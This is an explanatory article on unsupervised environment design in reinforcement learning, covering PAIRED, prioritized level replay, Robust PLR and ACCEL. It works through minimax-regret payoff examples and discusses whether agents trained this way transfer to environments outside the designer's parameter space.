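# Zero-shot transfer of adversarially trained agents beyond the environment space their designer specified

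## How is an agent trained against an adversary that designs its environments?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm chooses the simulated environments that an agent trains in and changes its choices as the agent learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and the first UED method. A designer specifies which features of the environment may vary, such as the positions of a maze's walls, but not their settings. An adversary then looks for settings that expose the agent's weaknesses. Researchers hope that an agent trained this way will also cope with environments that nobody put into the simulator. They test this by, for example, training the agent on small computer-generated mazes and then placing it in a maze that a person drew.

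### Levels and the environment space

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number the designer ties to the task. Its policy π, here a neural network, maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below one.

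The usual formal model of a single environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function that determines what the agent perceives of the current state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. Dennis and colleagues added a set Θ of free parameters that feed into the transition function, and called the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Choosing a value θ from Θ gives an ordinary POMDP, a fully specified environment called a level. Θ is the environment space, and here it can be treated as either the set of parameter settings or the set of levels they produce.

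The standard example is a maze on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles. The outer ring is solid wall, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles to fill. The free parameters are the agent's starting tile, the goal tile, and the positions of up to 50 blocks. The agent sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces, so it has to explore. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the number of steps the agent took and T is the number allowed. The reward is nearly 1 for a quick success and 0.1 for one that uses every allowed step. An agent that fails to reach the goal earns 0.

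Even in this toy example, a simple count gives more than 10^47 different mazes in Θ, so an agent will meet only a tiny fraction of them in training. Just as important, Θ leaves a lot out. Every maze has the same size, the goal never moves, and there are no doors, no lava and no second agent.

Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change between time steps. In their other test bed, a simulated one-legged hopper, θ is a sequence of extra torques that the adversary applies to the hopper's joints. Later papers mostly treat a level as a single fixed θ. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the environments and the policies, still defines Θ and the level in the same way.

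### Zero-shot transfer

Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance on new levels with no further training on them. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) frames it using two sets of tasks. The agent may train only on the first set and is then scored by its return on the second, without adapting in between.

Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning tend to perform badly on levels they haven't trained on. The generalisation gap measures this as the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on held-out levels from the same distribution. According to the explainer *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, closing that gap takes upwards of 10,000 training levels, even in gridworlds and simple video games. This is the easier case, because the same generator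 produces the training and test levels, whereas a hand-drawn maze need not resemble anything the generator tends to produce.

A designer wants zero-shot transfer when the deployment environments are too numerous or too poorly known to list. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of a bin in a warehouse. The designer cannot list every arrangement of the objects, some of which may be stacked on others, or say how often each will occur, but can easily specify that the objects have positions and that the positions vary. UED needs only that specification and is meant to produce the training distribution automatically. Dennis and colleagues grant that the method may be unnecessary where a designer can list the important cases, as in many games.

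### Three rules for choosing levels

A designer who provides Θ without any probabilities creates what philosophers and economists call a decision under ignorance, in which one knows what might happen but not how likely it is. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the competing rules for such decisions axiomatically. Dennis and colleagues noticed that each common way of picking training levels corresponds to one of these rules, with policies as the options, levels as the unknown states of nature, and return as the payoff.

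Domain randomization draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of how the agent performs. An agent that maximizes its average return over uniform draws follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which one treats all states as equally likely, having no reason to do otherwise, and maximizes expected payoff. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the limiting case of an adversary with a constant payoff, for which all levels are equally good choices.

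Random levels train an agent poorly because blocks placed at random on a grid form clutter and seldom form walls. *PAIRED*, a post on Google's research blog (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), shows an agent that trained on such clutter and then cannot find the goal in Four Rooms, a layout of four chambers with gaps between them. Four Rooms is a member of Θ, so random placement could produce it but almost never does. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharper case, a maze with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The agent needs a new skill only in the few mazes where the door blocks every route, and random sampling rarely produces them.

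Another weakness of Laplace's rule, which decision theorists have long complained about, is that its advice depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a small example. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second; the other pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option has the higher average payoff, 5 to 4. If the second state is split into two duplicates, so that each of the three states has probability one third, the second option wins, 5 to 4. Designers face the same problem when they sample mazes, because there is more than one way to sample uniformly. If the simulator first draws the number of blocks uniformly between 0 and 50 and then scatters them, the agent sees plenty of sparse mazes. If it draws uniformly from all the mazes in Θ, nearly every maze has close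 to 50 blocks, because there are so many more ways to place 50 blocks than 10.

A designer who cares about worst-case rather than average performance can let an adversary pick the level where the agent gets its lowest return. This applies Wald's maximin rule, which prefers the policy whose worst payoff is highest. In the maze, the adversary can wall in the goal, so the return is zero whatever the agent does and the agent has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues observed the same collapse in the hopper. They first limited the adversary's torques to a tenth of the agent's own strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 training iterations. Once the limit reached full strength, the agent's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

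Savage's rule, minimax regret, changes what the adversary maximizes. The regret of a policy on a level is the best return that any policy could get there, minus the return this policy gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. The adversary looks for the level where this number is largest, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret over Θ is smallest.

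Two payoff tables in the appendix to Dennis and colleagues' paper show where the other rules go wrong. In both, a payoff of 75 or more counts as success and a payoff of 0 or less as failure. The first table has two policies and two levels.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| π_B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks π_A because its worst case is 0, while π_B's is −1. That one-point difference comes from θ₂, a level neither policy can solve. Maximin therefore picks a policy that always fails over one that succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret picks π_B.

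The second table shows how average scores can mislead. Policy π_A scores 75 on all five levels. Each of the other five policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy.

| | Payoffs on θ₁ to θ₅ | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 75 on every level | 75 | 25 |
| π_B to π_F | 100 on four levels, 0 on one | 80 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects π_A, the policy that never fails. Under a uniform distribution over levels, each of the five risky policies has a higher expected score than π_A. The five average 80 on every level, so whatever probabilities the designer assigns, at least one of them has an expected score of 80 or more, which is higher than π_A's.

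The second example depends on the options being fixed policies. Suppose the agent can instead pick one of the five risky policies at random at the start of each episode. Its expected payoff is then 80 on every level and its largest regret is 20, lower than π_A's 25, even though it fails one episode in five. Minimax regret therefore prefers sure success when the agent must choose one of the table's fixed policies, but not when it can randomize among them.

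Minimax regret can also reverse its ranking of two policies when a third becomes available, because the third may raise the best achievable return in some environment. Gustafsson lists this among the rule's violations of plausible axioms. If the first table also had a policy that scores 0 on θ₁ and 100 on θ₂, the largest regret of π_B would rise to 101 while that of π_A stayed at 100. The rule would then rank π_A, which always fails, above π_B, which sometimes succeeds. This is hard to hold against minimax regret in particular, because Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy the violated axiom along with four others that look about as reasonable, including indifference to duplicate states. For environment design, the reversal means that regret is always relative to a set of policies, and a level counts as solvable only if some policy in that set can solve it.

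### Why impossible levels earn nothing

The main reason to train the adversary to maximize the agent's regret, rather than minimize its return, is that regret doesn't reward unsolvable mazes. If the adversary walls in the goal, the agent's return falls to zero, but so does the best achievable return, so the regret, which is the difference between them, is also zero. To gain reward, the adversary has to find levels on which a higher return than the agent's was achievable.

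Strictly, this requires all failures to receive the same reward. In the first table above, no policy solves θ₂, but π_B still has a regret of 1 there because one kind of failure receives 0 and another −1. So a reward function that grades failures can give the adversary a small reward for an impossible level. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee under the assumption that rewards differ less among failures than between failure and success.

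Regret also tends to order the levels by difficulty. Jaques and Dennis give the example of a hopeless agent that scores zero everywhere, so that its regret on each level is simply a perfect player's score. With the maze reward given earlier and a limit of 250 steps, the perfect player scores 0.964 when the goal is 10 steps away, 0.64 when it is 100 steps away, and 0 when it is behind solid wall. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the agent fails. Once the agent learns to solve that maze, its regret there disappears, and the adversary must move on to something slightly harder. This ordering comes from the bonus for speed. If every success gave a reward of exactly 1, with no discounting, all the solvable mazes that the agent fails would have the same regret, and the adversary would have no reason to begin with the easy ones.

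### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Nobody can compute regret exactly except in small tasks, because that would require the optimal policy for every level. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, replaces the optimal policy with a second learning agent, the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent one wants to train.

Each round of training starts with the adversary, a separate neural network, building a maze one object at a time. It places the start, then the goal, then makes 50 attempts to place a block. Attempts on occupied tiles have no effect, so the adversary can build a maze with fewer than 50 blocks. The agent and the antagonist then each play several episodes in the maze. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return. In the basic version, the adversary and the antagonist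 both receive this estimate as their reward, and the agent receives its negative. A standard learning algorithm then updates all three networks, and the adversary builds the next maze.

If the maze is impossible, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. To score higher, the adversary has to build a maze that the antagonist solves and the agent does not, or one that the antagonist solves faster. If the three reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour, then under suitable conditions the agent is playing a minimax-regret policy.

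It is not clear that the agent should train on regret, as it does in the basic version. The agent has no influence over the antagonist's return on a given level, so it can lower its regret only by raising its own return. But the antagonist's luck adds noise to the regret. Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve more complex mazes when they trained on the ordinary reward, but used agents trained on regret for their transfer tests.

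If the antagonist and the protagonist both fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues worried that a fixed antagonist might stop improving and hold the adversary back, so they tried two alternatives. One used whichever of two agents was doing better as the antagonist, and the other compared the best member of a population with the population's average. Both did worse than the original method. They attribute this to the adversary being able to coordinate with a fixed antagonist but not with a changing one.

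The adversary has the harder learning problem. It makes some fifty placements and receives one reward at the end, with little to indicate which placements earned it. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through all 169 tiles and chose start, goal, block or nothing for each. Agents that trained against it solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual version. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes. Regret is attractive because an impossible level earns the adversary nothing, but this suggests that the same property can hinder learning. If nearly all of its levels are impossible, the adversary gets long runs of zero reward, which don't show it how to improve.

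### Prioritized level replay

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), introduced by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), needs only a generator that returns a level for a given seed and a memory of the levels the agent has played, with no network to design levels. At the start of each episode, a weighted random choice determines whether the agent plays a level it has never seen or replays an old one selected by the algorithm. In this original version, the agent learns from both kinds of episode.

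PLR chooses among old levels according to how wrong the agent's own predictions were. Alongside the policy, the learning algorithm trains a value function, which estimates at every state how much return is still to come. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the error in those estimates, whether they were too high or too low. Jiang and colleagues argue that, in tasks with rare rewards, the error is small both on levels the agent has mastered, where it expects to succeed and does, and on levels far beyond its ability, where it expects to fail and does. Large errors come from levels at the edge of its ability, which it solves only sometimes. Impossible levels therefore drop to the bottom of the ranking, as they do in PAIRED, but without the need for a second agent that also fails on them.

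PLR turns scores into probabilities by rank. A level's weight is one divided by its rank, raised to the power 1/β, where β is a temperature that the user sets. If the memory holds three levels, β = 1 gives them probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, while β = 0.1 gives the first nearly all the probability. Scores go out of date because each one reflects the agent at the time it last played that level. PLR therefore mixes in a second distribution that favours neglected levels, in which a level last played 300 episodes ago is three times as likely to be chosen as one last played 100 episodes ago.

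PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. The unseen levels came from the same generators as the training levels. The method also lacked a theory connecting its error scores to regret or to any worst case.

### Robust PLR and the case for training on less

In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues connected PLR to adversarial training in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They treat PLR as a game with two teachers, a random generator that proposes levels and a curator that selects among them. The curator acts as the adversary. On this view, PLR needs two changes. Its score should estimate regret, which prediction error generally does not do, and the agent should stop learning from newly generated random levels.

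The resulting method is Robust PLR, or PLR⊥. A coin toss still determines whether the agent plays a fresh level or replays a stored one. On a fresh level, the agent plays without updating its policy, and the algorithm estimates the regret and stores the level if the estimate is high enough. On a replay, the agent learns from the level, and the algorithm updates the level's score.

It sounds perverse to collect experience and then refuse to learn from it. The reason is that random levels, if they count toward training, pull the agent away from the minimax-regret policy. Jiang and colleagues construct a simple environment to prove this, and with convenient numbers put in, it looks like this:

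| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of 1,000 ordinary levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in level 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generalist, better on level 1 | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Generalist, better on level 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

Suppose half the training episodes come from the adversary, which alternates between levels 1 and 2 because regret is highest there, and half are random draws, nearly all of them ordinary levels. A specialist averages 50 on the adversary's half and almost nothing on the random half, or about 25 overall. A generalist averages 26 on both halves, so the agent becomes a generalist. Even if it switches evenly between the two generalist policies, it expects only 26 on level 1, where 100 was possible, so its regret is 74. Without the random half, a specialist averages 50 and a generalist still averages 26. An agent that switches evenly between the two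 specialist policies has a largest regret of 50, the lowest any policy can reach in this environment.

In exchange, the minimax-regret agent scores zero on the thousand ordinary levels. Whether that is a good trade depends on where the agent will be used, which the minimax-regret rule does not take into account.

The same paper combines PAIRED and replay in a method called REPAIRED. PAIRED's adversary replaces the random generator, and the agent and the antagonist each keep a memory of high-regret levels. When they play a newly built level, the difference in their returns trains the adversary, but the two learn only from levels they replay from memory.

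### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

Robust PLR can store only levels that random generation produces. As the agent improves, fewer random levels still give it trouble, so the search slows down. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which alters levels already in memory.

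ACCEL works like Robust PLR until the agent has replayed a level and learned from it. The algorithm then makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level only if its estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, the process starts from empty rooms. A room with a few blocks added is hard for a beginner, so the algorithm stores it, and further edits to it may produce levels that are hard for the agent even after it has improved. Over many rounds, these random edits build up structure that random placement would almost never produce.

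This approach assumes that regret varies smoothly over Θ, so that a small change to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. The assumption holds only loosely in mazes, where one extra block in a narrow corridor can cut off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. Testing each edited level before storing it keeps such levels out of the agent's training.

An earlier method, POET, evolved environments for a simulated two-legged walker. It trained a population of agents and kept only levels on which the return fell between 50 and 300, a range set by hand. ACCEL trains a single agent and filters levels by estimated regret, which requires no knowledge of the task. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL, running on one graphics card, reached levels of comparable complexity with less than 0.05% of POET's interactions with the environment.

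By 2026, replay methods generally outperformed learned adversaries of the PAIRED kind, according to Mead and colleagues, who also find that replay methods fail as environments grow because they still depend on randomly generated levels. Their own method, DEGen, returns to a learned adversary and makes its task easier by having it build the level as the agent explores, filling in only the parts that come into the agent's view. The adversary receives rewards along the way, whereas PAIRED's adversary receives a single reward at the end.

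Impossible levels remain a problem in practice because the adversary is rewarded for estimated regret, and the estimate can be wrong. The common estimates give impossible levels low scores, but they also favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time, so training is too easy. Mead and colleagues' replacement finds harder levels, but it relies on the agent's own value function to judge what was achievable. If that function is too optimistic, an impossible level can appear to have high regret. They therefore set the score of any level the agent has never solved to zero. This removes the impossible levels, along with any solvable ones that the agent has so far failed every time.

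## What does minimax regret guarantee, and does any of it reach outside the space?

Suppose the practical problems were solved, so that the adversary measured regret exactly and training produced the minimax-regret policy for Θ. Several theorems describe what an agent with that policy could do, but they all concern levels inside Θ, and some depend on conditions that a designer can easily miss.

### Success wherever success is possible

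Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy solves every level in Θ that some policy can solve, provided two conditions hold. First, the returns must fall into two groups, successes and failures, and returns within each group must differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Second, at least one policy must succeed on every level where success is possible.

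To prove this, let π* be the policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Both π* and the best policy for a level succeed if the level is solvable and fail if it isn't, so the regret of π* is below C on every level in Θ. The minimax-regret policy's largest regret over Θ is no higher than that of π*, so it is also below C. But a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, because it scores no more than the best failure while some other policy scores at least the worst success. So the minimax-regret policy can't fail a solvable level.

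The maze reward in the same paper doesn't meet these conditions, because the gap between a failure and the slowest success is only 0.1, while successes differ by up to 0.9. Minimax regret can then select a policy that fails. Suppose the agent has 250 steps and only two possible policies, a thorough search and a quick dash. In an open room, the search finds the goal in 150 steps and the dash finds it in 10. In a winding maze, the search finds the goal in 220 steps and the dash never finds it.

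| | Return in the open room | Return in the winding maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough search | 0.460 | 0.208 | 0.504 |
| Quick dash | 0.964 | 0 | 0.208 |

Minimax regret picks the dash because, under this reward, succeeding slowly in the room produces more regret than failing in the maze. A smaller time penalty fixes this. If the reward were 1 − 0.5 × M/T, and ignoring discounting, every success would earn at least 0.5 and the conditions on the returns would hold. Minimax regret would then choose the search, whose largest regret would be 0.28, compared with 0.56 for the dash.

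The theorem requires a single policy that succeeds on every level, which is harder to satisfy when the agent sees only part of the level. For example, two levels might look the same from the starting position, each with two doors that lock behind the agent. The goal is behind the left door in one level and behind the right door in the other. Each level is solvable, but no policy reliably solves both, so the theorem doesn't apply. The best policy for each level is one that takes the correct door, so every agent keeps some regret on this pair however well it learns. An adversary that keeps returning to such levels can stall the agent's progress.

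### What holds at an equilibrium

The success theorem describes a policy but gives no procedure for finding it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent in PAIRED's training game plays a minimax-regret policy if the agent, the antagonist and the adversary are at a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and adversary could not gain even by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player whose payoff is the agent's regret. The game then has two players, and one's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best worst-case payoff.

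Without the condition about changing strategies together, the agent can fail a solvable level even at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose there is an easy level and a hard one, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A beginner solves only the easy level, and an expert solves both. If the agent and the antagonist are both beginners and the adversary always builds the easy level, no player gains by changing strategy alone. The adversary gains nothing by switching to the hard level, because both beginners fail there. The agent and the antagonist gain nothing by becoming experts, because beginners already solve the easy level. The regret would rise from 0 to 1 only if the antagonist became an expert and the adversary built the hard level at the same time.

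Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist on every level in Θ. The agent could always copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't outperform the agent on the level the adversary has chosen. Since the adversary chose the level where the antagonist's lead is largest, the antagonist can't be ahead anywhere else in Θ. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is. In the example with two beginners, the agent matches an antagonist that does badly on the hard level.

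An equilibrium also usually requires the adversary to keep several levels in play. Consider three deterministic policies and two levels:

| | Return on θ₁ | Return on θ₂ | Regret on θ₁ | Regret on θ₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects A, although A is not the best policy on either level. An agent would learn C if it trained only on θ₁ and B if it trained only on θ₂. If a share w of the episodes is on θ₁, the average returns are 9 for A, 10 − 2w for B and 10w for C, so A has the highest average only when w is between 0.5 and 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary has to keep w roughly within that range.

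None of these theorems proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Suppose the agent and the adversary take turns, each making its best reply to the other's last move. The adversary starts with θ₁ and the agent learns C. The adversary then moves to θ₂, where C has a regret of 10, and the agent learns B. B's only regret is on θ₁, so the adversary goes back there and the agent relearns C. This cycle can repeat forever without the agent ever playing A. Real training moves in small steps and may not cycle this way, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. A replay memory may help, since it can keep both levels in training at once. However, Jiang and colleagues state that their guarantees for replay methods hold only at an equilibrium and that they have no proof that training reaches one.

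### The price of random levels

Robust PLR does not train the agent on freshly generated random levels, and Jiang and colleagues bound how much harm training on them could do. Let p be the share of training on levels chosen to maximize regret, with the remaining 1 − p on random levels, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. At an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret over Θ exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most 2B(1 − p). The bound holds because random levels make up only 1 − p of training and no policy can gain more than B on any of them, which limits how far they can move the agent from the policy suited to the adversary's levels.

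Jiang and colleagues show that the harm can be real by constructing an environment in which the excess comes arbitrarily close to B(1 − p)/2. The previous section's example with specialists and generalists was one such case, with an excess of 24. The figures below assume that returns run from 0 to 100.

| Share of training on random levels | Excess regret allowed by the bound | Excess regret in the constructed environment |
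|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | just under 25 |
| 20% | 40 | just under 10 |
| 10% | 20 | just under 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

When random levels make up 50% of training, the bound equals the whole range of returns, so it rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when random levels are a small part of training. The constructed environment shows that a bound of this form could be at most four times tighter.

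Robust PLR doesn't train on random levels, so the excess disappears and its policy at equilibrium is a minimax-regret policy. REPAIRED has the same guarantee because its generator and curator both favor high-regret levels, so they don't train the agent toward different objectives.

The proof for Robust PLR, however, assumes that the curator can pick any level in Θ. In practice it can pick only from levels the random generator has proposed, which can be a much smaller set. Jiang and colleagues stress that replay methods depend completely on the quality of those proposals. An agent might therefore have the smallest possible regret over every level the curator has seen and still do badly in a rarely generated level such as Four Rooms.

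### Adding a level from outside

Each result so far bounds what happens on the levels in Θ. None of the bounds contains a term for a level outside it, and a single such level can overturn the choice of policy. Let the three policies from the earlier table face θ₃, a level that the designer's parameters cannot express:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Largest regret on θ₁ and θ₂ | Largest regret on all three |
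|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the designer's space contains only θ₁ and θ₂, minimax regret selects A, which scores 0 on θ₃, where 10 was possible. Including θ₃ would change the choice to B. The designer can't tell from the returns on θ₁ and θ₂ that leaving out θ₃ does harm, because those returns would be the same if A scored 10 on θ₃ and B scored 0, and then leaving it out would do none.

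Letting the agent mix policies changes little. On the first two levels, A is still the only minimax-regret choice, because giving any share to B or C raises the largest regret above 1. With θ₃ included, the best mixture plays B in 45 episodes out of 59, C in 9, and A, the only choice inside the space, in 5. The mixture's largest regret is about 1.61.

Some of the guarantee carries over to a new level if returns there are close to those on a level in Θ. Let r be the agent's largest regret over Θ, and suppose that every policy's return on the new level is within ε of its return on one particular level in Θ. The best achievable return is then at most ε higher than on that level, and the agent's own return is at most ε lower, so the agent's regret on the new level is at most r + 2ε. For a robot whose limbs are slightly heavier than any in training, ε might be small. In a maze, one extra block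 can reduce a return from 0.9 to 0, which makes the bound useless.

The bound also holds for a lottery between familiar levels. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which of two familiar mazes the agent enters. The best average return that one policy can get from this lottery is no higher than the average of the best returns on the two mazes, so the agent's regret stays at or below r. The lottery is technically a new environment if Θ contains only fixed mazes, but most people would probably call it familiar. In both cases, the assumption about how the new level relates to Θ has to come from the designer's knowledge of the task, because the minimax-regret rule doesn't provide it.

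### Weights on levels and the list of levels

Under minimax regret, the adversary chooses how much weight each level gets, so the designer doesn't have to. A designer who instead wants the best average return on θ₁ and θ₂ must choose the weights, and they determine which of A, B and C wins. B wins if θ₁ gets less than half the weight, A wins between 50% and 90%, and C wins above that.

When levels are weighted equally, duplicating one can change the winner, as in Gustafsson's example. On θ₁ and θ₂, A and B tie with an average of 9. Listing θ₁ twice lowers B's average to 8.67, so A wins, while listing θ₂ twice raises it to 9.33, so B wins. The largest regrets stay at 1, 2 and 10 throughout, because a copied level only repeats numbers already in the table. Milnor called this indifference to copies column duplication, and Gustafsson calls it state-individuation invariance. This property is useful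 in a space of mazes, where many layouts may differ only in blocks that the agent will never see or touch. Uniform sampling counts each of these layouts separately, whereas a regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing from extra copies.

The drawback of minimax regret is that it ranks policies only by their largest regret on any level. Gustafsson notes that this violates a strong form of dominance, the principle that one policy should rank above another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Suppose one policy has a regret of 5 on both θ₁ and θ₂, and another has a regret of 5 on θ₁ and 0 on θ₂. The second is plainly better, but minimax regret ranks them equally. A guarantee about the largest regret therefore allows a good deal of avoidable failure on other levels, as long as the regret on each is no higher than that maximum.

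Nor do the weights vanish entirely, because the scale of the rewards can play the same part. Tripling all returns on θ₂ gives A a regret of 3 there while B's largest regret stays at 2, so the rule now picks B. The speed bonus in the maze reward is an implicit weighting of this kind, since it makes failures in long mazes count for less. (Adding a constant to every policy's return on a level has no such effect, since it cancels out of the regret.)

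Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for finite problems with deterministic policies. It covers any ranking that meets two conditions. If one policy's worst return beats another's best, the ranking never places the second policy above the first, and it treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Every such ranking is equivalent to comparing average returns under weights that may differ from policy to policy. The minimax-regret ranking of A, B and C fits this description. With a weight of 75% on θ₁ for B and 50% for C, the averages are 9 for A, 8.5 for B and 5 for C. UED can therefore represent almost any rule for deciding under ignorance. But the weights apply only to members of Θ, so θ₃ can't receive any.

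The designer is therefore left to choose the list of levels. The axioms Gustafsson discusses don't help with that choice. They govern what should happen when someone adds an option, swaps two states or splits a state into duplicates, and they assume that the table already contains every state that matters.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage, who proposed minimax regret, met the same difficulty in his better-known theory of expected utility, the foundation of Bayesian decision theory. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply that theory outside a small world, meaning a simplified decision problem cut out of the full, unmanageable one.

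Savage's own example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The table for this problem has two states, one for a good egg and one for a rotten egg. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage's answer was to enlarge the table to four states, one for each combination of the two unknowns. A designer who learns that θ₃ is possible can enlarge the environment space in the same way, but in both cases this works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask.

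Savage distinguished two ways to make a world smaller. One is to ignore differences between states, so that a single state in the small world stands for many in the large one. The other is to drop states altogether, which he thought might be useful for states that the decision maker regards as virtually impossible. In a simulation of a warehouse bin, each arrangement of objects stands for all the real bins with that arrangement, whatever the lighting or the dust on the camera. If the simulator has no soft objects, it also drops every bin with a bag of rice in it, even though the designer may never have judged such bins impossible.

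Savage couldn't state a general rule for choosing a small world and believed the choice might rest on judgment and experience. He also found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms but yield probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world. He thought the danger of being misled by such a world was remote, but admitted he had no practical test for it. The analogy with UED isn't exact, since minimax regret uses no probabilities. Still, an agent can have low regret on every level in Θ whether or not the designer chose Θ well, so low regret is no evidence about the choice.

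Jiang and colleagues likewise warn that one can't expect robust zero-shot transfer from their own methods if the environments that the free parameters define don't sufficiently match the domain where the agent will work. They write that choosing suitable parameters for a given target can be very difficult, and that this problem affects every attempt to train a robust agent in simulation. An ordinary simulator also fixes what can and can't happen, but it doesn't list these limits. A designer who has to write down the free parameters at least has a chance to notice what is missing.

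### Does low regret require a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) offers the most promising argument for transfer outside Θ. It proves that an agent with low regret under a rich enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. A causal model can predict the effects of changes that never occurred in training. If worst-case training produces low regret across a wide Θ, the agent might learn such a model and rely on it outside Θ.

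In their setting, an environment is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The environment changes through local interventions, which transform a variable's value without regard to the others. An intervention might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or turn true into false. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability 0.3 and another with 0.7.

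Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, knowing the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions is enough to reconstruct the entire causal network among the variables that influence the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the policies are only near-optimal, with a regret of at most δ, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may lack weak causal links.

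The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. For an example with one hidden variable, suppose Y is 1 with unknown probability q and 0 otherwise, and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly. If we force Y to 0 with probability m and otherwise leave it alone, Y is 1 with probability (1 − m)q, so a perfect agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this product falls to one half. If the switch comes at m = 0.375, then q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, and an observer has learned q without seeing Y. To find out whether another variable X influences Y, the observer can force X to different values and check whether the switching point moves. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch a little early or late, which puts the estimate of q off by up to 10%.

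Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. An accurate causal model is enough to work out the optimal policy for a broader class of interventions, including some that change which variables depend on which, and for other goals in the same environment. Together, the two results describe how robustness to one set of changes can lead to competence on a larger set.

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under interventions on every environment variable, which is a problem for an agent trained on Θ. For example, no maze in Θ contains a door. If the causal network has no variable for doors, adding a door changes the set of variables, and Richens and Everitt say that such changes don't fit naturally into their framework. If the network has a door variable that stayed at "absent" throughout training, the theorem requires the agent to have low regret when that variable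 changes, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would still imply some causal knowledge, though less complete, but they don't prove this.

A minimax-regret policy may also not have low regret. Its worst-case regret is the smallest possible, but in the environment with the two specialists that was still 50 out of 100. The theorem's error bound is useful only when regret is small compared with the best achievable payoff.

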